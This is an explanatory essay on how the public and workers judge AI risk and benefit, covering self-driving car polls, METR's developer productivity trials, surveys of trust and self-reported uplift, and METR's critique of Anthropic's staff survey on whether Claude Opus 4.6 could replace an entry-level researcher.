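Availability affects beliefs about how often something happens, while dread concerns how bad it seems. In the 1970s and 1980s, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards and found that perceived risk was highest for those that seemed uncontrollable, involuntary and potentially catastrophic. Unfamiliar hazards with delayed or invisible effects formed another group. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while a group of experts, whose rankings followed annual deaths quite closely, put it 20th.

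When Slovic and colleagues asked the lay respondents to estimate annual deaths, their answers were much closer to the statistics than their risk ratings were, so ignorance of the death counts doesn't fully explain the ratings. Respondents also counted other things as part of "risk", such as the possibility of a disaster and whether the people exposed had any choice. Brauner and colleagues' German survey is consistent with this, since average ratings of AI's risk had little connection with average ratings of likelihood.

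Dread fits some of the evidence on self-driving cars, since a passenger can't take the wheel of a fully automated taxi the way a driver can in a partly automated car. But loss of control can't be the whole explanation, because passengers don't control trains either, and the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found that comfort with fully automated trains and subways had risen. Trains run on fixed tracks, and passengers are already used to someone else driving them, so familiarity may matter as much as control.

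Roger Kasperson and colleagues added a social explanation in 1988, which they called the social amplification of risk. News organisations, campaigners, officials and friends pass on information about an event, and each can make it seem larger or smaller. The reaction then has its own consequences. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody, but it led to stricter regulation and greater public opposition to nuclear power. The process can also play risks down, which may be why few of Li and colleagues' participants mentioned the misuse of data, a kind of failure that leaves no wreckage to photograph and often has no identifiable victim.

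It can still be rational to respond to a single crash. Suppose a company's cars have driven 3 million miles when they first kill someone. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, the chance of at least one death over that distance would be about 3%. If they were ten times as dangerous, it would be about 26%. A death that early is nearly nine times as likely with the dangerous cars, so it is good evidence that something is wrong. If the first death came after 300 million miles instead, it would be a good result for the company, because human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance. But the public might react the same way to both crashes, because the photographs would look the same and few news stories give the mileage.

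### Does fear rise after a crash?

AAA's polls allow a rough test. Hawkins, in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*, reported that the share of respondents afraid of self-driving cars rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in spring 2018, after several widely reported crashes, two of them fatal. In the next poll the figure was 71%, and AAA still blamed high-profile accidents. *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* covers a later increase from 55% to 68%. The table compares these changes with the three events that Abraham and colleagues highlight in their history of self-driving incidents: a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, a fatal Uber crash in March 2018, and the October 2023 incident that led the robotaxi company Cruise to leave the market.

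| Period | Share afraid | Major event in the period |
|---|---|---|
| Early to late 2017 | 78% to 63% | None |
| Late 2017 to spring 2018 | 63% to 73% | Uber crash |
| Spring 2018 to early 2019 | 73% to 71% | None |
| 2022 to early 2023 | 55% to 68% | None |
| Early 2023 to 2025 | 68% to 61% | Cruise incident |

Availability and social amplification would predict the rise in 2018, and 10 points is more than sampling error would usually produce if each poll had about 1,000 respondents. But fear had fallen by 15 points during 2017 without any obvious improvement in the cars, so a 10-point change is not unusual for this poll. The largest rise in the table came in a period with none of the three events. It may have been related to Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system whose fatal crashes the authorities were investigating, although the poll asked about cars that need no driver. Fear was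 lower after the Cruise incident than before it.

Fear also seems to have lasted longer than the burst of recorded incidents. According to Abraham and colleagues, recorded incidents in the database returned to their normal level within 6 to 12 months of the Uber crash. A year after the crash, Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reported that more than seven in ten drivers were still afraid, and that only 19% would be comfortable with their children or loved ones riding in a self-driving vehicle. With no polls in between, the figures don't show whether the crash had a lasting effect or the 63% recorded in late 2017 was unusually low.

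Surveys of worry about AI in general are equally ambiguous. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose from about four in ten in 2021 and 2022 to about half in 2023. Recorded deepfake incidents also surged in 2023. But chatbots became widely used at about the same time, and news coverage of AI grew too. More use could have produced more incidents, and more coverage could have increased both worry and database entries, even if AI's failure rate did not change.

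A poll already under way when a crash occurs would isolate the effect of the news much better than polls a year apart. Researchers could compare people who answered in the days before the crash with those who answered in the days after, as long as the two groups were otherwise similar. To find out whether the change in opinion was justified, they would still need to know how many miles the cars had driven.

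## How well do workers judge the AI they use?

Most people in AAA's polls had never ridden in a self-driving car. Workers who use AI every day have much more direct experience, so their opinions should depend more on how the tools perform. They often recognise errors in work they know how to check, but they are poor at estimating how much time AI saves them and can be very confident in wrong answers.

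### A trial that compared belief with time

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether programmers knew how much AI changed their speed. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour.

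The programmers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a reported bug, which took two hours on average. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. Only then did METR decide at random whether they could use AI on that task, so they couldn't save the easy tasks for one condition. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR then compared the average times:

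change in time = average time with AI allowed / average time without AI − 1

The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their task time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, AI increased their task time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% slower to 39% slower. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reports that a group of 34 economists predicted a time saving of 39%, and 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

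The 19% also came from the programmers' own reports to METR of how many minutes each task took. The same people could report how long a task had taken (an experience report) and still misjudge how long it would have taken without AI (a counterfactual estimate). If their faith in AI had affected their time records, it would probably have made AI look faster.

No programmer did the same task both with and without AI. Each did about 15 tasks, roughly half of them with AI, and the tasks took anywhere from minutes to hours, so a 19% slowdown would have been hard to notice. Lobentanzer attributes the slowdown to reviewing, debugging and integrating the AI's code, which took more time than the AI saved in writing it. Programmers may remember how quickly the AI wrote code more vividly than how long they spent correcting it, but the trial didn't test this.

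Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the trial that might have caused the slowdown and found evidence for five. They warn that many of these were specific to the setting, in which experts worked on large, demanding projects they already knew well. The AI tools used in the trial are also long out of date.

### Why the second trial was harder to read

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. By then, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that this had made the new results unreliable.

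The second trial covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had also been in the first trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new recruits, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks AI probably sped these programmers up, and by more than it estimated.

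According to METR, the trial was missing the tasks on which AI helped most. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. With AI, seven take 1.8 hours each and three take 24 minutes each, which cuts the total from 20 hours to 13.8, a saving of 31%. If the programmer submits only the first seven, the trial will show a saving of 10%.

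Other people declined to join the trial at all, and METR's cut in pay to $50 an hour probably made this worse. One participant completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. In early 2025 programmers could easily record how long a task took, but this had become difficult because people who set an AI agent to work often did something unrelated while they waited.

One way to avoid these problems is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This result did not rely on anyone's estimates, but the study was a pilot with a single task, and it compared two models with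 each other rather than AI with no AI.

### Speed is not value

Even an accurate estimate of time saved may overstate how much AI helps. In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, how AI changed the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. For value, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times across three wordings of the question.

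The two answers can differ and both be right, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If the other 90% of the week is unchanged, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + (30 × 0.1) = 3.9 weeks without AI. The academic can truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast, but would never have built the website without AI, and it may be worth very little.

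In an earlier note, METR (2026) sets out the general relationship. For someone who knows which tasks AI speeds up and divides the day to get the most value:

speed-up on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ speed-up on new tasks

Old tasks are the ones a person would have done without AI, and new tasks are the ones they do now that AI is available. Suppose a programmer spends four hours a day writing documents, at an hour each, and four hours changing code. A code change used to take five hours and now takes one. The programmer used to finish four documents and 0.8 of a code change a day, and now finishes four of each. METR assumes for illustration that the value of a day is √(documents × code changes).

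| What is compared | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do the old day's work | 8 hours | 4.8 hours | 1.7 times |
| Value produced in 8 hours | 1.79 | 4 | 2.2 times |
| Time to do the new day's work | 24 hours | 8 hours | 3 times |

A worker asked how much faster AI makes them could answer with the figure in either the first row or the last. METR suspects that people usually think of the tasks they do now, which gives the largest answer. The order of the three gains also depends on people knowing where AI helps them, and METR's first trial gives some reason to doubt that they do.

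The gap between speed and value can be even wider for a whole company, because a programmer's estimate usually leaves out the work AI creates for others. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data on 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive at coding, but the firms' software output did not rise as much. After firms adopted AI agents, colleagues took longer to review code. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* similarly describes programmers who wrote much more code with AI but did not release correspondingly more software.

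*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a company that had set out to double its output, estimated that each programmer's own use of AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5. The company's total output rose by a factor of 2.09, but the rest of the increase appeared across all programmers at once in early 2026, and the study could not determine how much of it came from AI. An employee who said that AI had doubled output might therefore have been right about the company's growth but wrong about its cause. The study also measured activity, which doesn't account for any later problems caused by poor code.

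### How far to trust the 3-times figure

METR has its own doubts about the survey. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those with strong views or unusual success with AI may have been more likely to reply. Response rates were much higher among METR's staff and their contacts, so the sample also over-represents people who know the organisation.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have corrected their estimates, or overcorrected them, because they knew about the 2025 trial. Their work may also differ from other respondents'. METR weakly favours the first explanation. If either of the first two is right, what people have read about AI affects their estimates of how much it helps them.

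The answers were not fully consistent either. One question asked how long the same valuable work would have taken without AI, and another asked what fraction of its value a person would have produced without AI. Someone who answers "twice as long" to the first should answer "half" to the second, but the gains implied by the two sets of answers differed noticeably. METR also looked at seven people who had reported at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. It could see the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

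Respondents thought that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR points out that this matches what the programmers in its first trial believed at about that time. They forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, which means working 1 / 0.76, or about 1.3, times as fast, but they were slower with AI. The respondents were different people doing different work, so their estimate could still be right, but its match with the programmers' mistaken forecast is not evidence for it.

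### Why there is no standard correction

Workers don't always overestimate AI's benefit by the same amount, as an older trial shows, so analysts can't simply subtract the error. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues recruited 95 freelance programmers in 2022 to write a simple web server. Half, chosen at random, had GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant. Among the 35 in each group who finished, the average time was 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a saving of 56%.

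The Copilot users estimated their gain at 35%. Peng and colleagues, most of whom worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft, call this an underestimate. The underestimate is larger if the users meant a 35% increase in productivity, which would save only 26% of the time (1 − 1/1.35). But the interval for the measured time saving ran from 21% to 89%, so the users could have been about right.

The trial by Peng and colleagues shows that workers' estimates can't be corrected by subtracting a fixed amount. METR's programmers remembered a time saving of 20% but had a measured slowdown of 19%, so they overestimated AI's effect by 39 percentage points. Subtracting 39 points from the 35% saving that Copilot users estimated would give a slowdown of 4%. Even subtracting 22 points, the smallest error compatible with METR's interval, would leave a saving of 13%, which is below the whole range that Peng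 and colleagues measured.

The group without Copilot watched a one-minute video about it and then estimated how much it would have helped them. Their average estimate was 35%, the same as that of the people who had used Copilot for an hour, so the users' answers may have come largely from what they expected.

Task and setting probably explain much of the difference between the two trials. The web server was a small, self-contained exercise, while METR's programmers worked on projects with a million lines of code. The tools also differed. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cautions that the studies finding gains used different generations of models from those finding losses.

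In some settings, users can at least tell whether an AI tool helps or hinders their work. In *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025), students finished a task in 35% less time with Copilot and passed an average of 6.3 automated tests, compared with 4.2 without it. In their comments, they said Copilot had made them faster.

Workers can also be right on average even when their individual answers don't show which of them benefit. Lobentanzer describes a study of 252 physicians who used AI to draft their notes, 86.5% of whom thought they were spending less time on documentation. Greater use of the tool was associated with slightly less documentation time, about 30 seconds per scheduled hour for every 10-percentage-point increase in use. But the physicians who perceived a saving were no more likely to have had one (the odds ratio was 0.975, where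 1 means no relationship), so a hospital could not have used the survey to identify which doctors the tool was helping.

Across research on programmers, self-reports are more favourable than measurements. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, collected 167 results on AI and productivity. Of those based on people's perceptions, 71% were positive, compared with 55% of the objective ones. The results came from different studies of different tasks, so the 16-point gap doesn't measure how far people exaggerate. Some of the gap may come from how the questions were worded. A programmer who disagrees that AI has improved their productivity could mean that it made no difference or that it made things worse.

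### Confidence in wrong answers

Time is only indirectly related to reliability. To test whether users can judge reliability itself, researchers need to compare users' confidence in an answer with whether it is correct. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a pilot study in several countries, made this comparison for a set of problems. On the problem with the starkest result, 93.8% of people who consulted ChatGPT believed its answer, but only 13.0% of everyone who attempted the problem got it right.

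The study reports a gap of 80.8 points between the two figures, but their denominators differ because the 13.0% includes people who did not use ChatGPT. If only half the participants had used it, and all the correct answers had come from them, 26% of users would have been right and the gap would still be 68 points. The result shows that users can be badly overconfident, but it comes from one hard problem, so it doesn't establish how overconfident they usually are.

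Models' stated confidence may lead workers to overestimate their reliability. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models gave an average confidence of 88% in answers that were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on difficult questions, which are often the ones users are least able to check.

In the experiment described in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people were less confident in the AI's answers than in their own, with ratings of 3.41 and 4.21 out of 5. The gap varied with how the AI presented its uncertainty and was widest when the AI gave no indication of it. A rating of 3.41 can't be compared directly with an accuracy of, say, 79%, because nobody knows what accuracy a respondent has in mind when choosing 3 or 4. To test whether people are overconfident, researchers have to ask for a probability or ask about particular answers.

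### What programmers mean by trust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs one of the largest surveys of trust in AI at work. In 2025, 46% of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it (ADTmag, 2026). The following year, Stack Overflow (2026) announced that more than 87% had some level of trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year".

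Most of that increase could come from a change in the question. The 2026 survey asked how far people trusted AI's output as part of their work and offered these answers:

| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 respondents |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
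| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

The 87% figure combines every answer that contains the word "trust" without a "not" before it. A programmer who checks everything AI writes could truthfully have chosen "distrust" in 2025 and "trust it when the output is easy to verify" in 2026 without changing their mind. The figure falls to 23% if it counts only people who trust AI for many tasks, and to 7% if it counts only those who also trust it with important decisions.

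The new question is still an improvement because it asks about conditions, which lets respondents express that reliability depends on the task. The answers also fit how programmers report using AI, which is mainly where they can catch its errors. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), they mostly used it to write code in areas they already knew (67%) and to find bugs (61%). Only 20% used it to deploy or run live systems, where a mistake reaches customers.

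Looi (2026) surveyed 147 professional programmers for *Developer Perceptions and Adoption in AI-Assisted Software Development*, and about 74% thought AI had improved the quality of their code. Looi recruited them through personal email and social media contacts and did not examine their code. Chen and Stratton's records from 718 firms suggest the opposite. After firms adopted AI agents, a larger share of code updates needed revision and reviewers left more comments.

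Both findings could be true. Reviewers may be sending back more drafts because AI makes it easy to submit large or hasty ones, while the code that passes review is as good as before or better. The two studies also cover different people. But the rise in revisions is a reason not to treat the 74% as a measurement of quality, particularly since a programmer may count a change as finished before a colleague finds a fault in it.

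### Who checks, and who trusts without checking

A worker who checks AI's output has better evidence about its reliability than one who passes it on. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists had sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on the output of about a third of their requests, for instance by asking ChatGPT to check or revise something. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. All three researchers work for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The main limitation, though, is that chat records omit checking done elsewhere, so a scientist who redid a calculation by hand would appear to have accepted the answer.

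More experienced programmers seem to distrust AI more. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that 20% of the most experienced programmers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey "highly" distrusted AI. They may notice more errors, or they may give AI harder work, on which it fails more often. We can't distinguish these explanations using the survey because it didn't record the tasks or the errors.

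Trust also varies with seniority. In August 2026, Charter, a workplace research company, surveyed 5,002 American office workers who used AI. Peck (2026) reported in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* that 32.8% of executives trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with 34.8% of managers and 16.3% of other workers. These figures don't support the claim by Charter's researchers that executives were leaning on AI "more than anyone", since managers scored slightly higher and the sample of 503 executives has a margin of error of about 4 points. But the gap between both groups and other workers is far too large to be due to sampling error.

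Brian Elliott, one of Charter's researchers, suggested that AI is good at the summaries executives ask for and less good at the specific problems their staff solve. If so, each group may be judging its own uses correctly. Executives may also see AI's output only after somebody else has corrected it, which would give them a better impression of the tool than its users have. The survey did not test either explanation or record whether executives act on AI's advice.

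METR has proposed asking managers, instead of individual workers, how much value AI adds. Managers see a whole team's results, so they are better placed to notice that faster coding has not led to more finished software. But if they also trust AI too readily, asking them could replace one bias with another. Managers who trust AI's answers too readily might still estimate their team's output accurately, but nobody has yet tested managers' estimates against measurements.

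### Complaints and measurements

Programmers' most common complaint about AI matched what researchers found in company records. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 66% were frustrated by AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", according to ADTmag, and 45% said debugging AI's code took more time. In 2026, Chen and Stratton reported longer reviews and more frequent revisions, which such code would cause. The survey figures don't show how often the code was wrong, and the programmers who complained were not necessarily those whose work appears in the records. But they identified the right problem, as Claude Code users did when they complained about sloppy work.

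Wittig and colleagues also found that results on productivity across the research were mostly positive, while five of the eight results on the tools themselves were negative, mainly because users criticised the tools' accuracy. Both can be true because a tool that often makes mistakes can still save time if the mistakes are quick to fix.

Hospital warning systems can fail in ways that complaints don't reveal. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, sold a model that predicted which patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Lobentanzer describes an outside evaluation of the model that covered 38,455 hospital stays. Its accuracy score was the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. At the threshold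 a hospital might use for alerts, the model missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis.

Nurses and doctors could see every false alarm and complain about it, but a missed case produced no alarm for them to complain about at the time. Although staff would eventually have learned that a patient had sepsis, finding the miss rate required an audit that matched each diagnosis in the records with the alerts. Lobentanzer cites that audit and no survey of staff, so the case does not show that workers had already identified the problem. The case also concerns an older version, and Epic has since released one that hospitals can train on their own patients' data.

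### What workers judge well

Workers are good at reporting what they did. METR learned from the programmers in its second trial that tasks were missing, and their accounts explained a bias that METR could not have detected from the timings alone. The programmers only had to remember which tasks they had decided not to submit, not guess what would have happened under different conditions.

Workers also know whether they want a tool, and experience does change their answers to that question. Peng and colleagues asked both groups in the Copilot trial for the highest monthly price at which they would want to hear about the product's release. Those who had used it said $27.25 on average, and those who had only seen the video said $16.91, even though both groups gave the same estimate of its effect on speed. After an hour with Copilot, users had apparently learned something about its value to them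 that they couldn't express as a percentage of time saved.

Preferences are more convincing when people give up money for them. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because a language model estimated the salaries and partly because some people offered more than they earned. The programmers who turned down $50 an hour to avoid working without AI gave up real money. They may have wanted AI because it was faster or because it made the work less tiring, and either would be a good reason for an employer to provide it.

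As with the complaints about Claude Code, workers' reports are most useful as evidence of reliability when they describe a specific output that someone can check. A physician who reads an AI-drafted note straight after an appointment can tell whether it lists the wrong medicine. But to estimate how many minutes the tool saved that month, the same physician has to rely on memory of how long notes used to take.

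## Can a developer's staff survey show what a model cannot do?

In February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not replace one of its junior researchers. The conclusion was probably correct, but the survey couldn't establish it, because the employees could only guess what the model might do with better tools than the ones they had seen it use.

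### Why Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, lists capabilities that call for extra precautions. At the time, one was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic feared that a model with this ability could speed up AI development so much that the company's methods of assessing risk would no longer work.

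The company tested for this ability with research tasks that any model able to do the job should pass. Failing them is strong evidence that a model lacks the ability, but passing is much weaker evidence that it has it, because a model can be good at short, well-defined tasks and still be unable to run a project for a week. The tests therefore stop being informative once models pass them.

By early 2026, Opus 4.6 could pass most of the tests meant to rule the ability out, according to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on how it tested the model. One task was to speed up a piece of machine-learning code. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup, and the model achieved a 427-fold speedup. On a separate set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have ruled the ability out, and the model scored 0.61. It still failed a few tests, such as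 writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, but Anthropic no longer considered the tests useful for this purpose.

Anthropic had already surveyed its staff about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. As the automated tests became less useful, the staff's opinions mattered more.

### Five answers that changed

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 had a greater than 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. They were to assume better scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and memory. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

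Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with their answer to this question. For example, some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic published the result as 0 out of 16.

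The conversations may well have cleared up real misunderstandings, since a researcher needs to be able to do a week's work. But Anthropic disclosed for METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR replied that the phrase "none of the participants" was therefore inaccurate. Fifteen people had put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one hadn't given a direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct its risk report, which relied on the same survey.

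Anthropic had also not decided in advance what result would count as crossing the threshold. It expected a model that could do the job to receive "many affirmative responses", but a reader can't tell whether five out of 16, nearly a third, would have counted as many.

### METR's objections

METR examined the questions and read summaries of the follow-up conversations. It called an objection "significant" if it created meaningful uncertainty about a claim and "minor" if it was very unlikely to change the main conclusion. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR published the review without redactions.

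One significant objection was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 45% had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Anthropic was using the survey to support a claim that the risk of catastrophe was very low, and answers from 16 people who all put the chance at 45% would not support that claim. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

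METR also doubted that staff could judge the matter accurately, given how badly the programmers in its 2025 trial had misjudged AI's effect on their speed. It was especially sceptical of guesses about a model's best performance from people who had not used it for long. On Anthropic's code-speeding task, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold improvement with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold improvement with an experimental one. Someone who had worked only with the standard scaffold would have had little reason to expect the higher figure. Employees learn from everyday use how reliable a model is with existing tools, but Anthropic was asking them what it could do with tools that nobody had built yet.

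METR rated the selective follow-up as a minor problem. It worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, although it had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case. But following up only with people who gave a particular answer biases the count even without pressure. Suppose that 4 of the 16 believe the model could do the job, and that each of the 16 has a 20% chance of ticking the wrong box. On average, 3.2 of the four believers and 2.4 of the other twelve will say yes, for a total of 5.6. If the company then talks to everyone who said yes and corrects every mistake, the count falls to 3.2. The company misses the believers who ticked "unlikely" by accident, 0.8 on average, so the final count is a fifth too low. Following up with all 16, or with a few of the other eleven as well, would have avoided this.

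Another of METR's minor objections was that the wording could nudge employees towards understating what the model could do. The form was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and ASL-4 is the set of safeguards that Anthropic would need if the model crossed the threshold. Staff read at the start that their answers were a main input to the decision on whether those safeguards were needed. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

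Another significant objection would apply even if every employee had been right. The question about a replacement researcher didn't cover the possibility that a model might greatly accelerate AI research without replacing anyone, for instance by writing the code, running the experiments and analysing the results while humans chose what to study. METR considered such acceleration enough to create the risks that worried Anthropic.

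### What zero out of 16 can establish

METR's last objection was the small sample, which it also rated as minor. If a share *q* of all technical staff believe that the model could do the job, the chance that a random sample of 16 contains none of them is (1 − *q*)¹⁶. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is reasonably compatible with the result:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) = 0.17

So up to about 17% of the staff could have held the view. Counting the person who never answered directly as a yes raises the limit to about 26%. Using the first answers instead, 5 out of 16, gives a 95% range of 11% to 59%. To bring the limit down to 1%, Anthropic would have needed to survey about 300 people and find that none of them held the view.

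Even 17% is generous, because the 16 respondents were not a random sample. Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles, because its heaviest users might have work that is unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged that this choice had a drawback, since people need a lot of experience with a model to have an informed opinion of it.

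The 17% limit applies to the share of employees who hold an opinion, not to the probability that the opinion is true. Even if every employee had answered "unlikely", they could all have been wrong, perhaps because they used the same scaffold. If the correlation between colleagues' errors is 0.3, Clemen and Winkler's formula implies that 16 colleagues provide about as much information as three independent judges.

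Likelihood ratios can illustrate how far such a result should move a reader. Suppose that 16 reassuring answers have a probability of 0.9 if the model can't do the job, and 0.4 if it could do it with tools that nobody has tried. A reader who initially saw a 10% chance that the model had the capability would now see a chance of about 5%, which is a real reduction but still not very low.

### Why METR agreed anyway

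METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this mainly on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of science. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. Much of the outside evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so it supports the conclusion but does not show that Anthropic had good grounds for its decision in February.

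Anthropic did not treat the survey as decisive proof. It called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and chose to publish a sabotage risk report, as it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold. It also had better evidence than the 16 answers. When Anthropic looked at how its staff used the model for programming, it found a significant number of real research tasks that the model had failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. A model that fails such tasks is not a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, at least with its current tools, and another person can check each failure.

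### A stronger model and similar answers

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Most outsiders therefore couldn't use it to form their own opinion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview includes a similar survey, this time of 18 people.

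| First answers | Opus 4.6 (16 staff) | Mythos Preview (18 staff) |
|---|---|---|
| Already a replacement for an entry-level researcher | 2 | 1 |
| Could become one within three months | 3 ("likely") | 4 (a 50% chance) |
| Yes answers after follow-up | 0, with one person not answering directly | No follow-up |

In their first answers, five out of 16 staff said yes about Opus 4.6 and four or five out of 18 said yes about Mythos Preview, depending on whether the two groups overlap. The share saying yes did not rise, although the published headlines give the impression that belief in a replacement went from nobody to a few people. Yet Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. Either staff's answers to this question depend only loosely on how capable the model is, or the samples are too small to show a change, or both. With so few people, even a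 doubling of support could easily go unnoticed.

Anthropic suspected that the Mythos numbers would have fallen after a "clarifying dialogue", as they had before. But the earlier dialogue was only with respondents on one side, so that fall is a poor guide to what would have happened after a dialogue with both. Leaving the original answers unchanged at least lets readers interpret them for themselves.

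Anthropic later published more of the survey alongside its next model. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the staff as close to 50–50 on whether Mythos could handle ambiguous week-long tasks, and more optimistic about well-defined ones. Questions like these are better suited to a survey because an employee could have given the model such a task and seen the result.

### What "four times as productive" means

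Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than without AI. The answers varied widely, but their geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very large answers, was about 4 times their productivity without AI. The equivalent survey for Opus 4.6 found an average gain of 152%, or about 2.5 times the output, and a median gain of 100%, or twice the output.

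*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, objects that nobody outside the company could tell what the figure meant. Redwood distinguishes several kinds of uplift. A fourfold uplift could mean that a company values AI as much as it would value having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. It could also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. The second can be true when the first is far from true, as in METR's example of the academic who built a website only because AI made it quick.

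Redwood's own guess for the first kind was about 1.55 times, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. It stressed that it had low confidence in this estimate, which, like the staff's answers, is not a measurement. Redwood wrote that if it came to believe the figure of 4 instead, its median forecast for AI that fully automates programming would shorten from four years away to about 1.3.

Anthropic estimated that the observed uplift made overall progress less than twice as fast, not four times as fast. It argued that researchers also need computing power to test new ideas at scale, so faster staff spend more of their time limited by the supply of chips. The estimate mattered because Anthropic's revised policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress.

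Redwood agreed that progress would speed up by less than the staff did. Its rough model, when staff work faster but the computing power available for experiments stays the same, is:

pace of AI progress = ⅔ × (speed-up of staff)^0.55 + ⅓

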